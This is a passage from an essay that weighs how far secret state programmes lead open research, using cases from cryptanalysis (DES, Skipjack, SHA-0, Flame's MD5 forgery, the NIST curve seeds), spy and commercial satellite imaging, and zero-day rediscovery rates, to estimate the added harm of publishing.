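Coppersmith explains that IBM discussed with the NSA whether to publish its reasons for choosing the S-boxes. They concluded that publication would reveal a powerful technique that worked against many ciphers, and so weaken "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography.

That explanation makes sense only if the NSA believed that some important countries lacked the method. As with public keys, the agency's own knowledge of the method was no reason to think that publishing it would be harmless.

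The NSA could have been wrong about what other countries knew, since it had no sure way to find out what Soviet mathematicians had discovered. A secret agency may also keep things secret out of habit. Coppersmith wrote twenty years later, partly to dispel the rumours of a trap door, and warned readers that he had strong opinions about the history of DES. The published S-boxes confirm that IBM defended against the attack, but his account is the only evidence of why IBM kept quiet about it.

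The length of the lead is also a reason not to apply a large discount. Suppose an academic had discovered the method in 1976 and correctly guessed that the NSA knew it. Publication would have given it to everyone else about 14 years before they actually got it. In the formula for added harm, the terms for other states and criminals would have been large because they had not found the method themselves.

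By 1990 a paper on differential cryptanalysis could save other people much less time than in 1976, because open researchers were closer to finding the method themselves. Den Boer had come close in 1988, and the British mathematician Sean Murphy published the method against FEAL in the same year as Biham and Shamir. If Biham and Shamir had kept their work secret, attackers would probably have learned the method within a year or so. The estimated harm of publishing had therefore fallen a great deal since 1976, even though the NSA knew the method at both dates.

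### Linear cryptanalysis

In his 2004 essay *The Legacy of DES*, Schneier concluded from this history that the NSA had been two decades ahead of open work in the 1970s. He guessed that its lead had since shrunk to perhaps a couple of years. But a single number can't describe the lead well, because DES had much less protection against some attacks than others.

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric, a Japanese company, published another way to attack DES in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*. The attacker looks for a simple equation linking some message bits, some encrypted bits and some key bits that holds noticeably more or less than half the time. In the full version of the fifth S-box, for example, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, when chance would give 32. An equation that is usually false is as useful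 as one that is usually true, because the attacker can reverse it.

By linking such equations, Matsui found one for three rounds of DES that is true with probability 0.695. If an equation has probability p, the attacker needs about 1/(p − 1/2)^2 messages to learn one bit of information about the key with 97.7% confidence. For three rounds, that is about 26 messages. Over 16 rounds the probability is much closer to one half, so the number is far larger. Matsui's first paper gave it as 2^47, and in 1994 he reduced it to 2^43 and found a key by running twelve workstations for fifty days. Later researchers reduced the attack's complexity to about 2^39, according to *Conditional Linear Cryptanalysis*.

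These are known plaintexts, meaning the attacker needs messages and their encrypted forms but doesn't have to choose the messages. Linear cryptanalysis needs fewer messages than the differential attack, and they are easier to get, but it was still less practical than trying every key.

IBM had a rule against S-boxes that were too close to linear, but it applied to each output bit separately. The weakness in the fifth S-box appears only when the attacker combines all four output bits. Coppersmith acknowledged that a stricter rule covering every combination of output bits would have made DES more resistant to Matsui's attack, and he did not remember IBM having such a rule. This is good but not conclusive evidence that his team did not know of the attack. Larger S-boxes would also have helped, but a 1974 chip had no room for them.

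Donald Davies revealed another gap in 1987 when he described an attack that exploits the bits neighbouring S-boxes share, but it required more messages than DES can encrypt. In *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, Biham and Biryukov later reduced its complexity to about 2^50, below that of exhaustive search. They also suggested rules for S-boxes that would have prevented the attack.

It is much harder to say what the NSA knew. The agency may have been as ignorant of linear cryptanalysis as IBM, or it may have known the attack and left DES exposed on purpose. Another mailing-list post, *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* (Dillinger, 2015), quotes a message in which Dave Howe, a fellow contributor, thought the second possible. Howe suggested that the NSA protected DES against the differential attack because IBM already knew that one and might leak it, but had no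 such reason to reveal an attack that only the NSA knew. His account is consistent, but no published document supports it, and the weakness in DES would look the same whether or not the NSA knew of the attack.

### Skipjack

The NSA designed Skipjack itself, so IBM's knowledge is not a confounding factor. Skipjack is a block cipher with 80-bit keys and 32 rounds, suitable for classified information. In 1993 the government announced it as part of the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The design was secret, but the government let five outside cryptographers, including Tuchman, review it. One of them, Dorothy Denning, examined its resistance to differential cryptanalysis, according to the review as reproduced by PRIVACY Forum.

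The government released the Skipjack design on June 24, 1998. *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) lists first results dated the next day. By July 2 the researchers had shown that, in a version of the cipher with three of its 320 XOR operations removed, an attacker could find the key with about 500 chosen messages and a few seconds on a personal computer.

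The following year they presented an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds, which they explain fully in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005). The attack reverses differential cryptanalysis by looking for a difference that can never occur. Skipjack divides each block into four words. If two messages differ only in the second word when they enter round 5, their fourth words must be identical after round 16. If they differ only in the first word after round 28, working backwards shows that their fourth words must have been different after round 16. These results contradict each other, so no pair of messages can start and finish in this way. An attacker can therefore discard any guessed key that implies a pair did.

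The attack would take about 2^78 steps, which is only about four times faster than trying every key. At the speed of the machine that broke DES in 1998, it would take more than 100,000 years. It doesn't work on all 32 rounds, because discarding the wrong keys would take longer than trying every key. Skipjack was therefore still safe to use, but it had almost no security margin against a method that outsiders had developed within a year.

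According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, Schneier speculated that the NSA had not known about impossible differentials when it designed Skipjack. An agency that knew the attack would probably have added a few rounds, since they take little extra computation. But in 1990 Gilmore had drawn the opposite conclusion from almost the same pattern in DES. An attack worked on 15 rounds and failed on 16, which he took as a sign that the designers had known exactly how many rounds they needed. He also had evidence that almost any change to DES weakened it, and Coppersmith later confirmed that he was right. Nobody from the NSA has said anything similar about Skipjack, and outsiders can't tell from its one spare round whether the agency calculated precisely or was lucky.

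Skipjack's single S-box suggests a different kind of hidden knowledge. In *On Reverse-Engineering S-Boxes with Hidden Design Criteria or Structure*, Biryukov and Perrin (2015) found that a random S-box would have at most a 1 in 2^54 chance of resisting linear cryptanalysis as well as Skipjack's does. The NSA must therefore have used some method to improve that resistance. Skipjack's S-box resists differential cryptanalysis no better than a typical random one.

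The NSA had revised this table by August 1992, according to a secret memo quoted in *the S-1 Algorithm* (Schneier, 1995). The revision came before Matsui published his attack on DES, which suggests that the agency already understood linear attacks. But it may have learned about them from related attacks on FEAL that researchers published between 1990 and 1992. The improved table gave no protection against the attack on 31 rounds, which works with any numbers in the table.

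## Satellite imaging: a visible state lead that commercial suppliers narrowed

Outsiders can estimate the state lead in spy satellites much better than in cryptography, where they still can't tell whether the NSA knew about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s. Hobbyists can track a satellite's orbit from their gardens, and the laws of optics limit how much detail a telescope of a given size can show. Outsiders could therefore estimate what state satellites could see and compare it with the images companies were selling.

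### How the gap narrowed

The United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite in August 1960, under a secret programme called Corona. Aircraft caught the satellites' film capsules as they came down by parachute. Corona's first cameras showed details about 12 metres across, and by 1967 newer ones showed details of about 2 metres. The programme ended in 1972, but the government kept the pictures secret until 1995. The Soviet Union had its own photographic spy satellites from 1962.

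In 1976 the United States launched the first KH-11, a satellite that sends its pictures to the ground electronically, so analysts no longer had to wait for film. Officials had debated the idea for many years, as The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* recounts. Everybody else had to make do with much coarser pictures:

| Year | Images that outsiders could get | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
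| 1972 | Landsat 1, a US civilian satellite | 80 m |
| 1986 | SPOT 1, a French satellite | 10 m |
| 1987 | Soviet film images sold abroad | 5 m |
| 1992 | Russian film images sold abroad | 2 m |
| 1999 | Ikonos, a US commercial satellite | 1 m |
| 2014 | WorldView-3, a US commercial satellite | 31 cm |

Customers could thus buy 2-metre images about 25 years after Corona first took images that sharp. Since 2014 the detail on sale has barely improved, and companies have competed more on speed. *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the American company Vantor photographed the venue of its sales meeting from orbit and put the 30-centimetre image on its website 13 minutes later. Another American company, Planet Labs, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. The French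 research institute Ifri (2026) writes that until the early 2010s only states had access to images that combined about one-metre detail with frequent repeat passes.

### Estimating what a secret satellite can see

Light spreads slightly as it enters a telescope, so two points on the ground merge into one if they are too close together. A wider mirror reduces the spreading, and a lower orbit brings the telescope closer to the ground:

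finest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

The size of the KH-11 spy satellite's mirror is secret, but outsiders usually assume 2.4 metres, the same as the Hubble Space Telescope's. In green light, at a wavelength of 500 nanometres, a mirror of that size 250 kilometres up could show details of about 6 centimetres. WorldView-3 has a 1.1-metre mirror and orbits at 617 kilometres, which gives about 34 centimetres. The KH-11's estimated advantage is therefore a factor of about 5.4, which is 2.2 from its larger mirror multiplied by 2.5 from its lower orbit.

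Vantor advertises 31 centimetres for its WorldView-3 satellite, slightly better than the formula allows. That figure is the width of ground covered by one pixel, which is not quite the same as the smallest detail a viewer can make out. The effect of distance can be checked against a photograph that WorldView-3 took of a damaged Starlink satellite in December 2025, from 241 kilometres away. Scaled to that distance, 31 centimetres becomes 12 centimetres, the same figure that *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit* gives for the image.

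Outsiders could check their estimate of the secret satellites' resolution on August 30, 2019, when President Trump published a sharp picture of an Iranian rocket launch site. Satellite spotters quickly identified the satellite that took it, a descendant of the KH-11 launched by the United States in 2011. Analysts estimated the picture's resolution at about 10 centimetres. The satellite had viewed the site at an angle, so its distance from the site was greater than its altitude. At a distance of 400 kilometres, the formula also gives 10 centimetres.

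One picture can't show the best the satellite can do, especially since Trump seems to have posted a photograph of a printed copy. Even so, the estimate was close, and the outsiders made it without help from anyone in the programme. They knew much less about how often the satellites could photograph a place or how quickly the pictures reached a commander.

### Making availability a legal test

No private company had an imaging satellite in 1992, when the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act authorised the Commerce Department to license them. The Act and a 1994 directive from President Clinton gave the American industry a new push, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002). The government already worried that other countries were building their own satellites or trying to buy the data. The White House's summary of the directive, *Foreign Access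 To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, promised favourable treatment for satellites whose image quality was available or planned on the world market. This test was more generous than the one for encryption in the same decade because it included planned satellites, whereas officials assessing encryption considered only what foreign firms were already selling.

Congress wrote a stricter comparison into law for Israel. A 1996 amendment allows American companies to sell images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Brothers (2020) told a government advisory committee that the limit had been 2 metres since 1998. Zerbini and Fradley point out in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* that foreign firms sold sharper images from 2012. The Department of Commerce nevertheless kept the limit in 2018, because it found that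 foreign firms did not supply such images readily, consistently and in sufficient quantities. In July 2020, eight years after the foreign sales began, the department accepted that they did and reduced the limit to 0.4 metres in its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020).

In the same year the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, began to compare every new satellite with what others already sold. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sets out three tiers:

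- A satellite is in Tier 1 if foreign companies, or others outside NOAA's control, already offer substantially the same data. Its licence has only the conditions that the law requires.
- A satellite is in Tier 2 if only other American licence holders offer such data. The government can order its owner to stop collecting or selling images of a place for a time, a power known as shutter control.
- A satellite is in Tier 3 if nobody offers such data. It is subject to shutter control too, and the Defense or State Department can add restrictions for a year, which it can normally extend to three at most.

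NOAA reasoned that no restriction on a Tier 1 satellite's owner could prevent the harm the satellite might do, because customers could get the same data elsewhere. It knew of about 29 foreign systems in 2006, and over the next 14 years foreign owners launched or planned more than 250 others. NOAA also suspected that American restrictions had added to this growth by driving some companies abroad. For example, American companies could not sell satellite radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 metres.

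The rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020), treats data as available only if somebody other than a government can readily and consistently obtain them, so a picture that only a KH-11 could take doesn't count. A commercial satellite as good as the KH-11 would be in Tier 3 and could face the tightest restrictions, even though the US government had owned such satellites for decades. The officials who wrote the rule knew that states had better satellites, and decided that this was no reason to be lenient.

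### Who gained from images on sale

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Journalists used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk. Many news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The US government surely had sharper images of Minab than the journalists did, but the public couldn't see them.

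Arms-control analysts have also benefited. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California searched Planet's images and found more than a hundred missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that commercial images have also helped outsiders document mass graves in Ukraine, detention camps in China and the destruction of Gaza.

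Armed groups can use such images too. The State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) accuses Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, of giving the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, images to target American forces. The document gives no evidence for this, so it is weaker support than the journalists' published pictures.

Iran is the best-documented case of a smaller state that bought what it could not easily build. Russia built and launched Iran's Khayyam satellite in 2022. Analysts had put its resolution at one metre, but its published images suggest 0.7 metres, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also bought a satellite already in orbit from a Chinese firm, and got access to another Chinese firm's ground stations to operate it. They used it to target American forces,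 according to *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026). It may have helped them plan an attack on March 14 that damaged five refuelling aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia.

An attacker doesn't need the best satellite to hit a parked aircraft. A KC-135, a common American refuelling aircraft, is about 41 metres long, or nearly 60 pixels at 0.7 metres per pixel. It would be almost 140 pixels long in one of Vantor's images and nearly 700 at 6 centimetres per pixel. The extra detail might help an analyst identify the equipment on board, but it would be of little use to the attacker. The United States could therefore keep a large lead in image detail while Iran obtained most of what it needed to do harm.

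### Limits during the 2026 war

Planet began restricting its images within a week of the first strikes. On March 6 it imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran and nearby allied bases. On April 4 it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet applied the restriction to all images since March 9, releasing them only case by case. *Blind Spots* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) gives this sequence. Vantor also restricted access, but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

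Russia and China could photograph American bases with their own satellites, so these limits made little difference to what they could see. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied soldiers and civilians. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that American officials and members of Congress were worried about Iran in particular. The worry was reasonable, but CJR reported in May that there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's images, and that Iran had other sources. Iran could still have benefited from such images indirectly. MizarVision, a Chinese firm that published the positions of American forces, worked partly with images sold from Western satellites, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*.

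The government had done something similar in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail, and the Pentagon bought all its available time there. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking website, says the purchase gave the Pentagon exclusive rights. The Pentagon may have wanted the extra coverage, but exclusive rights also kept the pictures from everyone else. The Pentagon's own satellites already took much sharper pictures, but it evidently didn't think this made it harmless for others to have the Ikonos ones.

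In 2026 the government asked companies to cooperate instead of using shutter control, which it has never formally invoked. It may not have had the power to order every company to stop, because the 2020 rule exempts Tier 1 satellites. But the government is these companies' largest customer, so they had good reason to agree.

NOAA warned in 2020 that customers would go elsewhere, and it was largely right. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped showing. In May, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms, including Chang Guang and MizarVision, which suggests it also saw foreign suppliers as a large part of the problem.

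Journalists could also find substitutes, but these were worse. To count the damage to American bases, the *Washington Post* had to start from 128 pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media. Its reporters checked 109 of them against coarser images from a European civilian satellite and found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, according to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. That was far more than American officials had acknowledged. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, suspected that embarrassment was the real reason for the indefinite hold. He thought a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem.

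Lair is probably right about aircraft and ships, which move. A delay does less to protect a radar station or a headquarters, because an attacker could usually find those on images from before the war, but it does stop an attacker from checking quickly whether a strike has worked. An indefinite hold adds little protection beyond that of a delay, and it keeps journalists and aid agencies from ever checking what happened. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring access, but in November American researchers were still complaining of restrictions, which by then also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

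The restrictions may have worked better against groups without a Chinese or Russian supplier. Nobody has published evidence either way, and such groups are hard to study because they don't disclose their failed attempts to get images.

### Where the claim was true

When Ikonos went into orbit in 1999, the United States, Russia and perhaps a few other states already had one-metre images. Most governments did not, and neither did practically any newspaper, company or armed group. If the satellite's owners had argued that it posed less risk because states already had such images, they would have considered only the actors who needed Ikonos least and ignored nearly all its potential customers.

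By 2026 the case for a discount was much stronger, at least for Iran. Iran had a Russian-built satellite, a Chinese one and access to Chinese images, so one more American image would probably have added little to what it could do. This argument depends on suppliers that investigators can name and whose images they can examine, not on the secret American satellites, which are better than any of these.

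### Selling images and publishing a method

Companies that sell satellite images have more control over who uses them than authors have over published papers, which matters for the estimate of harm. A company can choose its customers, delay delivery and withdraw access. On March 6, a researcher found that he could no longer open images of the Iranian coast that he had viewed a day earlier, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs Extends Satellite Blackout Over Middle East*. An author can also delay a paper, but can't take it back after publication if a reader turns out to be dangerous.

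Images also lose value with age, at least for attacks on moving targets, while an attacker can keep using a published method until defenders respond. And a customer who buys an image doesn't learn how to build a satellite. In these respects, the history of satellite imaging probably understates the risk of publishing a method.

A seller's control is incomplete, though. Companies can't recall images that customers have already downloaded, and firms such as MizarVision can republish what they buy. Cutting customers off also gives them a reason to find a source that nobody else controls. In 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to images that the US had bought from American companies, and Vantor then noticed more governments wanting their own satellites. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites that show details as small as 25 centimetres. Kelevitch points out that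 it made them with a Finnish company, so it still depends partly on Finnish export policy.

Owning a satellite is closer to having a method, because the owner can keep taking new pictures without asking the company that sold it. Iran's purchase fell somewhere in between, since a Chinese firm operated the ground stations. An AI company that offers a model over the internet can, much like Planet, cut off a customer or close the service. If it publishes the weights, it gives up that control, and the model, unlike a satellite, can be copied and run by anyone with suitable computers.

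## How an outsider can judge whether a secret programme is ahead

Outsiders could estimate what spy satellites saw because the laws of optics also apply to secret telescopes. Most fields have no comparable law, so a researcher who says a secret programme is surely ahead is guessing. The guess is more useful as a probability, because the researcher can put it into the formula for added harm and revise it when evidence appears.

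### Which secret leads become known

Some secret leads in cryptography lasted for years, such as GCHQ's in public-key encryption and IBM's in differential cryptanalysis, but they do not show that agencies are usually ahead. We know about them only because somebody declassified them, leaked them or worked them out. Secret projects that failed are less likely to become known, because officials have little reason to publicise them and historians have less reason to look for them.

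Suppose an agency works on 100 hard problems and gets ahead of open researchers on 10 of them. If six of those leads and only three of the 90 failures eventually become public, outsiders will know of nine projects. Two-thirds of those will be leads, although the agency got ahead on only a tenth of its problems.

Secrecy hides successes too, including four of the ten in this example. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. If so, the public knows very little about what the NSA's mathematicians have achieved since, and the known cases can't show whether agencies get ahead more or less often than people think.

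A fairer test is to take published results and count how many an agency already had. Three of the block cipher attacks described earlier make a very small sample. The NSA clearly had differential cryptanalysis before open researchers did, but outsiders can't tell whether it was also first with linear cryptanalysis or impossible differentials. That is one clear lead in three, a much weaker record than a list of famous leads suggests.

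### Why silence proves little

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change an estimate:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the agency has the result ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

Evidence hardly helps an outsider judge whether a secret programme is ahead if the outsider would be about as likely to see it either way. The absence of public signs is usually evidence of this kind, because an agency would hide a result if it had one and would otherwise have nothing to show.

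In an invented example, a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an agency has a certain result. If it does, there is a 5% chance that outsiders will see some sign of it within a year. If it doesn't, there is still a 1% chance that they will see something that looks like a sign, such as a false rumour.

| What outsiders see in a year | Chance if the agency has the result | Chance if it does not | New estimate |
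|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 95% | 99% | 29% |
| A sign | 5% | 1% | 68% |

A year of silence lowers the estimate by only one percentage point, while a sign more than doubles it. Twenty years without a sign would lower the estimate to 16%, assuming that the yearly chances stay the same and that the agency, if it has the result, has had it all along. But GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for almost 28 years, so a 5% yearly chance of a sign may be too high for a piece of mathematics that few people know about.

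A large machine is harder to hide than a proof. When newspapers reported in January 2014 that the NSA was trying to build a quantum computer, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it "improbable" that the agency could be far ahead without anybody knowing, according to DW's *NSA building super computer* (2014). Such a machine needs specialised equipment and physicists whose colleagues would notice if they disappeared. If a working machine had only a 30% chance of escaping notice, the absence of any reports of one would lower the estimate in the example from 30% to 11%.

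An agency's silence is evidence that it has a result only if the agency is more likely to be silent when it has the result than when it doesn't. Georgy Flyorov had such evidence in 1942, when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. An agency that never publishes is silent whether or not it has the result, so its silence isn't evidence.

### An unexplained correction to a standard

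A hash function, such as Merkle's Snefru, produces a short fingerprint of a message, called a digest. People usually sign the digest instead of the whole message. A forger who finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same digest, can therefore get one message signed and attach the signature to the other.

In May 1993 the US government adopted an NSA-designed hash function now called SHA-0. The following April, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in it, but didn't say what the flaw was. *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), a mailing-list post, points out that the correction added only a single line of assembly code.

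SHA-0 expands sixteen 32-bit words of a message into 80 words, one for each step of the calculation. It makes each new word by XORing four earlier ones. The corrected version, SHA-1, also rotates each new word by one bit.

In 1998, outsiders learned why the rotation in SHA-1 mattered, when Chabaud and Joux, two researchers at a French military electronics centre, published an attack on SHA-0 in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. Their attack flips one bit in one of the 80 words, then flips bits in the next five words to cancel the effects. An attacker can choose only the first 16 words, and a fixed rule generates the rest from them, so the flips have to fit that rule. In SHA-0, the first bit of each new word depends only on the first bits of earlier words, and the same is true of the other 31 positions. An attacker can therefore study one position at a time, which leaves only 65,536 patterns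 to check. The rotation in SHA-1 mixes the positions, so this shortcut no longer works.

Chabaud and Joux's attack on SHA-0 would take about 2^61 steps, compared with 2^80 for a search that ignores how the function works, making it about half a million times faster. They could not beat the simple search against SHA-1, the version the NSA had corrected. Because the correction stops their method, the agency probably knew the attack or a close relative of it by April 1994, about four years before it appeared in print.

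An outsider in 1994 could have reached a similar conclusion without knowing the attack. Suppose she had put the chance that the NSA had a real attack at 20%, and thought the agency was fifty times as likely to correct a year-old standard if it had one than if it did not. The correction would have raised her estimate to about 93%. The changes to the DES S-boxes had been a similar clue.

The correction is also evidence against a very long lead. The NSA presumably didn't know about the flaw in May 1993, or it would not have released a design that it would have to correct in public. Every cryptographer could see from the correction which line to study, yet they took years to find the attack. The NSA's change of advice on elliptic curves in 2015 was harder to interpret, because there was no corrected formula for outsiders to compare with the old one.

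### A new attack in the Flame malware

In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. The *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had developed it together. Flame could spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature.

The makers of the Flame malware forged a Microsoft signature by exploiting MD5, an old hash function for which researchers had published collisions in 2004. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one harmless and one that let them sign software as Microsoft. A neglected part of Microsoft's licensing system signed the harmless certificate, and the signature was valid for the other one too.

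To forge the certificate, Flame's makers needed a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker takes two different beginnings and calculates endings that make the digests match. Open researchers had published a way to do this in 2007, and free software for it was available from mid-2009. One of those researchers, Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI, had only the malicious certificate, but he reconstructed the colliding part of the missing one and found that the attack matched no published method. CWI quoted him in its announcement as saying that the design "required world-class cryptanalysis". He thought it reasonable to assume that work on the method had begun before June 2009, according to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*.

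The cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame malware looked much less like a secret lead after closer study. Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, worked out most of the method from a single certificate. They estimated that it took about 2^49.3 MD5 calculations, roughly 27 times as many as the 2^44.55 needed for the best published attack. That is roughly 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores, which a university group could have managed. Fillinger and Stevens found no sign of superior techniques, and several parts of the attack were worse than published ones.

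Fillinger and Stevens think it unlikely that the makers had a better attack and held it back. Nobody had yet published a way to reconstruct an attack from one certificate, so the makers had no obvious reason to hide their best work. If they had been worried about revealing what they knew, they could have used the free software.

Flame is excellent evidence that some state had a working attack on MD5, but poor evidence that the state was ahead of public research. The first reports on Flame confused the two, which is easy to do when a tool contains something new. Flame's makers may have been ahead for a time if they developed the method before 2007. One security laboratory found a trace of Flame, or of an early version, from that year, but nobody has shown that that version already contained the attack.

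### A leaked budget for quantum computing

The reports of January 2014 drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents describe a plan to build a code-breaking quantum computer as part of a $79.7 million programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets". A large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers that protect RSA messages.

Raymond Laflamme, a quantum physicist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, rated his surprise at zero out of ten. Experts already assumed that the NSA was working on the problem, so they learned little from the confirmation. The budget was not much more informative, because it covered a wider programme and an agency can spend money without succeeding.

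The documents also contained a technical target that outsiders could compare with published work. The NSA expected its scientists to have full control of two semiconductor qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by the end of September 2013. Cartwright (2014) notes in *NSA keys into quantum computing* that physicists in Innsbruck had already entangled 14 qubits made from atoms in 2010. But published research had demonstrated only single qubits in silicon, so the NSA may have been slightly ahead with that material if it met its target. Jonathan Home, a physicist in Zurich, suggested that the agency might have chosen silicon because large arrays are easy to build, though he added that correcting errors in it is harder.

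The project's goal of two qubits is good evidence that it was nowhere near breaking codes, though there could have been a better project elsewhere that the leak missed. Leaked working papers still give outsiders a fairer sample than declassified success stories do, because they include projects that have not succeeded and may never do so.

### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography based on the solutions to a certain kind of equation. In 2000 the US government published a list of standard curves. Part of each equation came from hashing a number called a seed, so anyone could check that the designers had not picked a convenient curve.

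The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that it had tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available explanation, which was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke sentence, something like a request for a pay rise. The exact sentence was lost, and even finding it might not have ended the suspicion, because a cheat could have tried many versions of a joke.

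In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its model Claude, found that the story about the NIST elliptic curve seeds was wrong, and that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result with his own program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, a widely used curve, was the 1,842nd number the generator produced after starting at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

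This left the NSA few options for planting a weak curve. If the agency could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years as the starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017 two cryptographers described a way of planting a weak curve that relied on 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the discovery completely rules out this method. The generator produces about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published, which remains unexplained. He allowed for 16 curves at each starting time to cover whatever the reason is.

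There was never much evidence for the suspicion that the NSA had cheated. The agency seldom explains its choices, so unexplained seeds were likely whether or not it had cheated, which makes them very weak evidence. SHA-0 was different because the agency publicly changed something, which it rarely does without a reason. The discovery about the seeds doesn't settle whether the NSA knew of an attack on elliptic curves in general, since such an attack could work even if the agency chose the seeds innocently.

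### How often two people find the same software flaw

Software flaws are one of the few subjects where researchers have counted independent rediscoveries. A zero-day is a flaw for which nobody has released a fix. Governments that keep zero-days for spying have to consider whether somebody else will find them.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws from a private group whose records covered 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's store in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years.

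*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a much higher rate. The July version used more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% were found by at least two people within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. The October revision lowered the overall figure to 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system.

Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a private group was keeping secret and asked whether they later became public, whereas Herr and colleagues started with flaws already disclosed and asked whether anyone else had found them too. People who report flaws to the same software maker often search the same code with similar automated tools, while people who write exploits for governments may look elsewhere and work more by hand. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month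 of the original flaw's disclosure, which suggests that many people were searching the same places at about the same time.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of exploits last no more than about a year and a half. If flaws disappeared at a steady rate, that would be about 17% a year. Some flaws in the data became public because their finders chose to disclose them, so these losses may not all be rediscoveries.

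Neither study shows how often two states secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar criticism of the RAND report, which measured how often a secret group's flaws became public. A researcher deciding whether to publish a flaw also needs the reverse figure, the chance that a particular secret group already has it. The group RAND studied lost about 80 flaws to public disclosure in 14 years. If the public had found 8,000 flaws in the same products over that time (an invented number), the chance that the group had a given one would be about 1%, even though 40% of the group's own flaws became public. The chance would be higher for serious flaws, which such groups prefer, and the chance that at least one state had the flaw would be higher still.

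### What AI does to the rate

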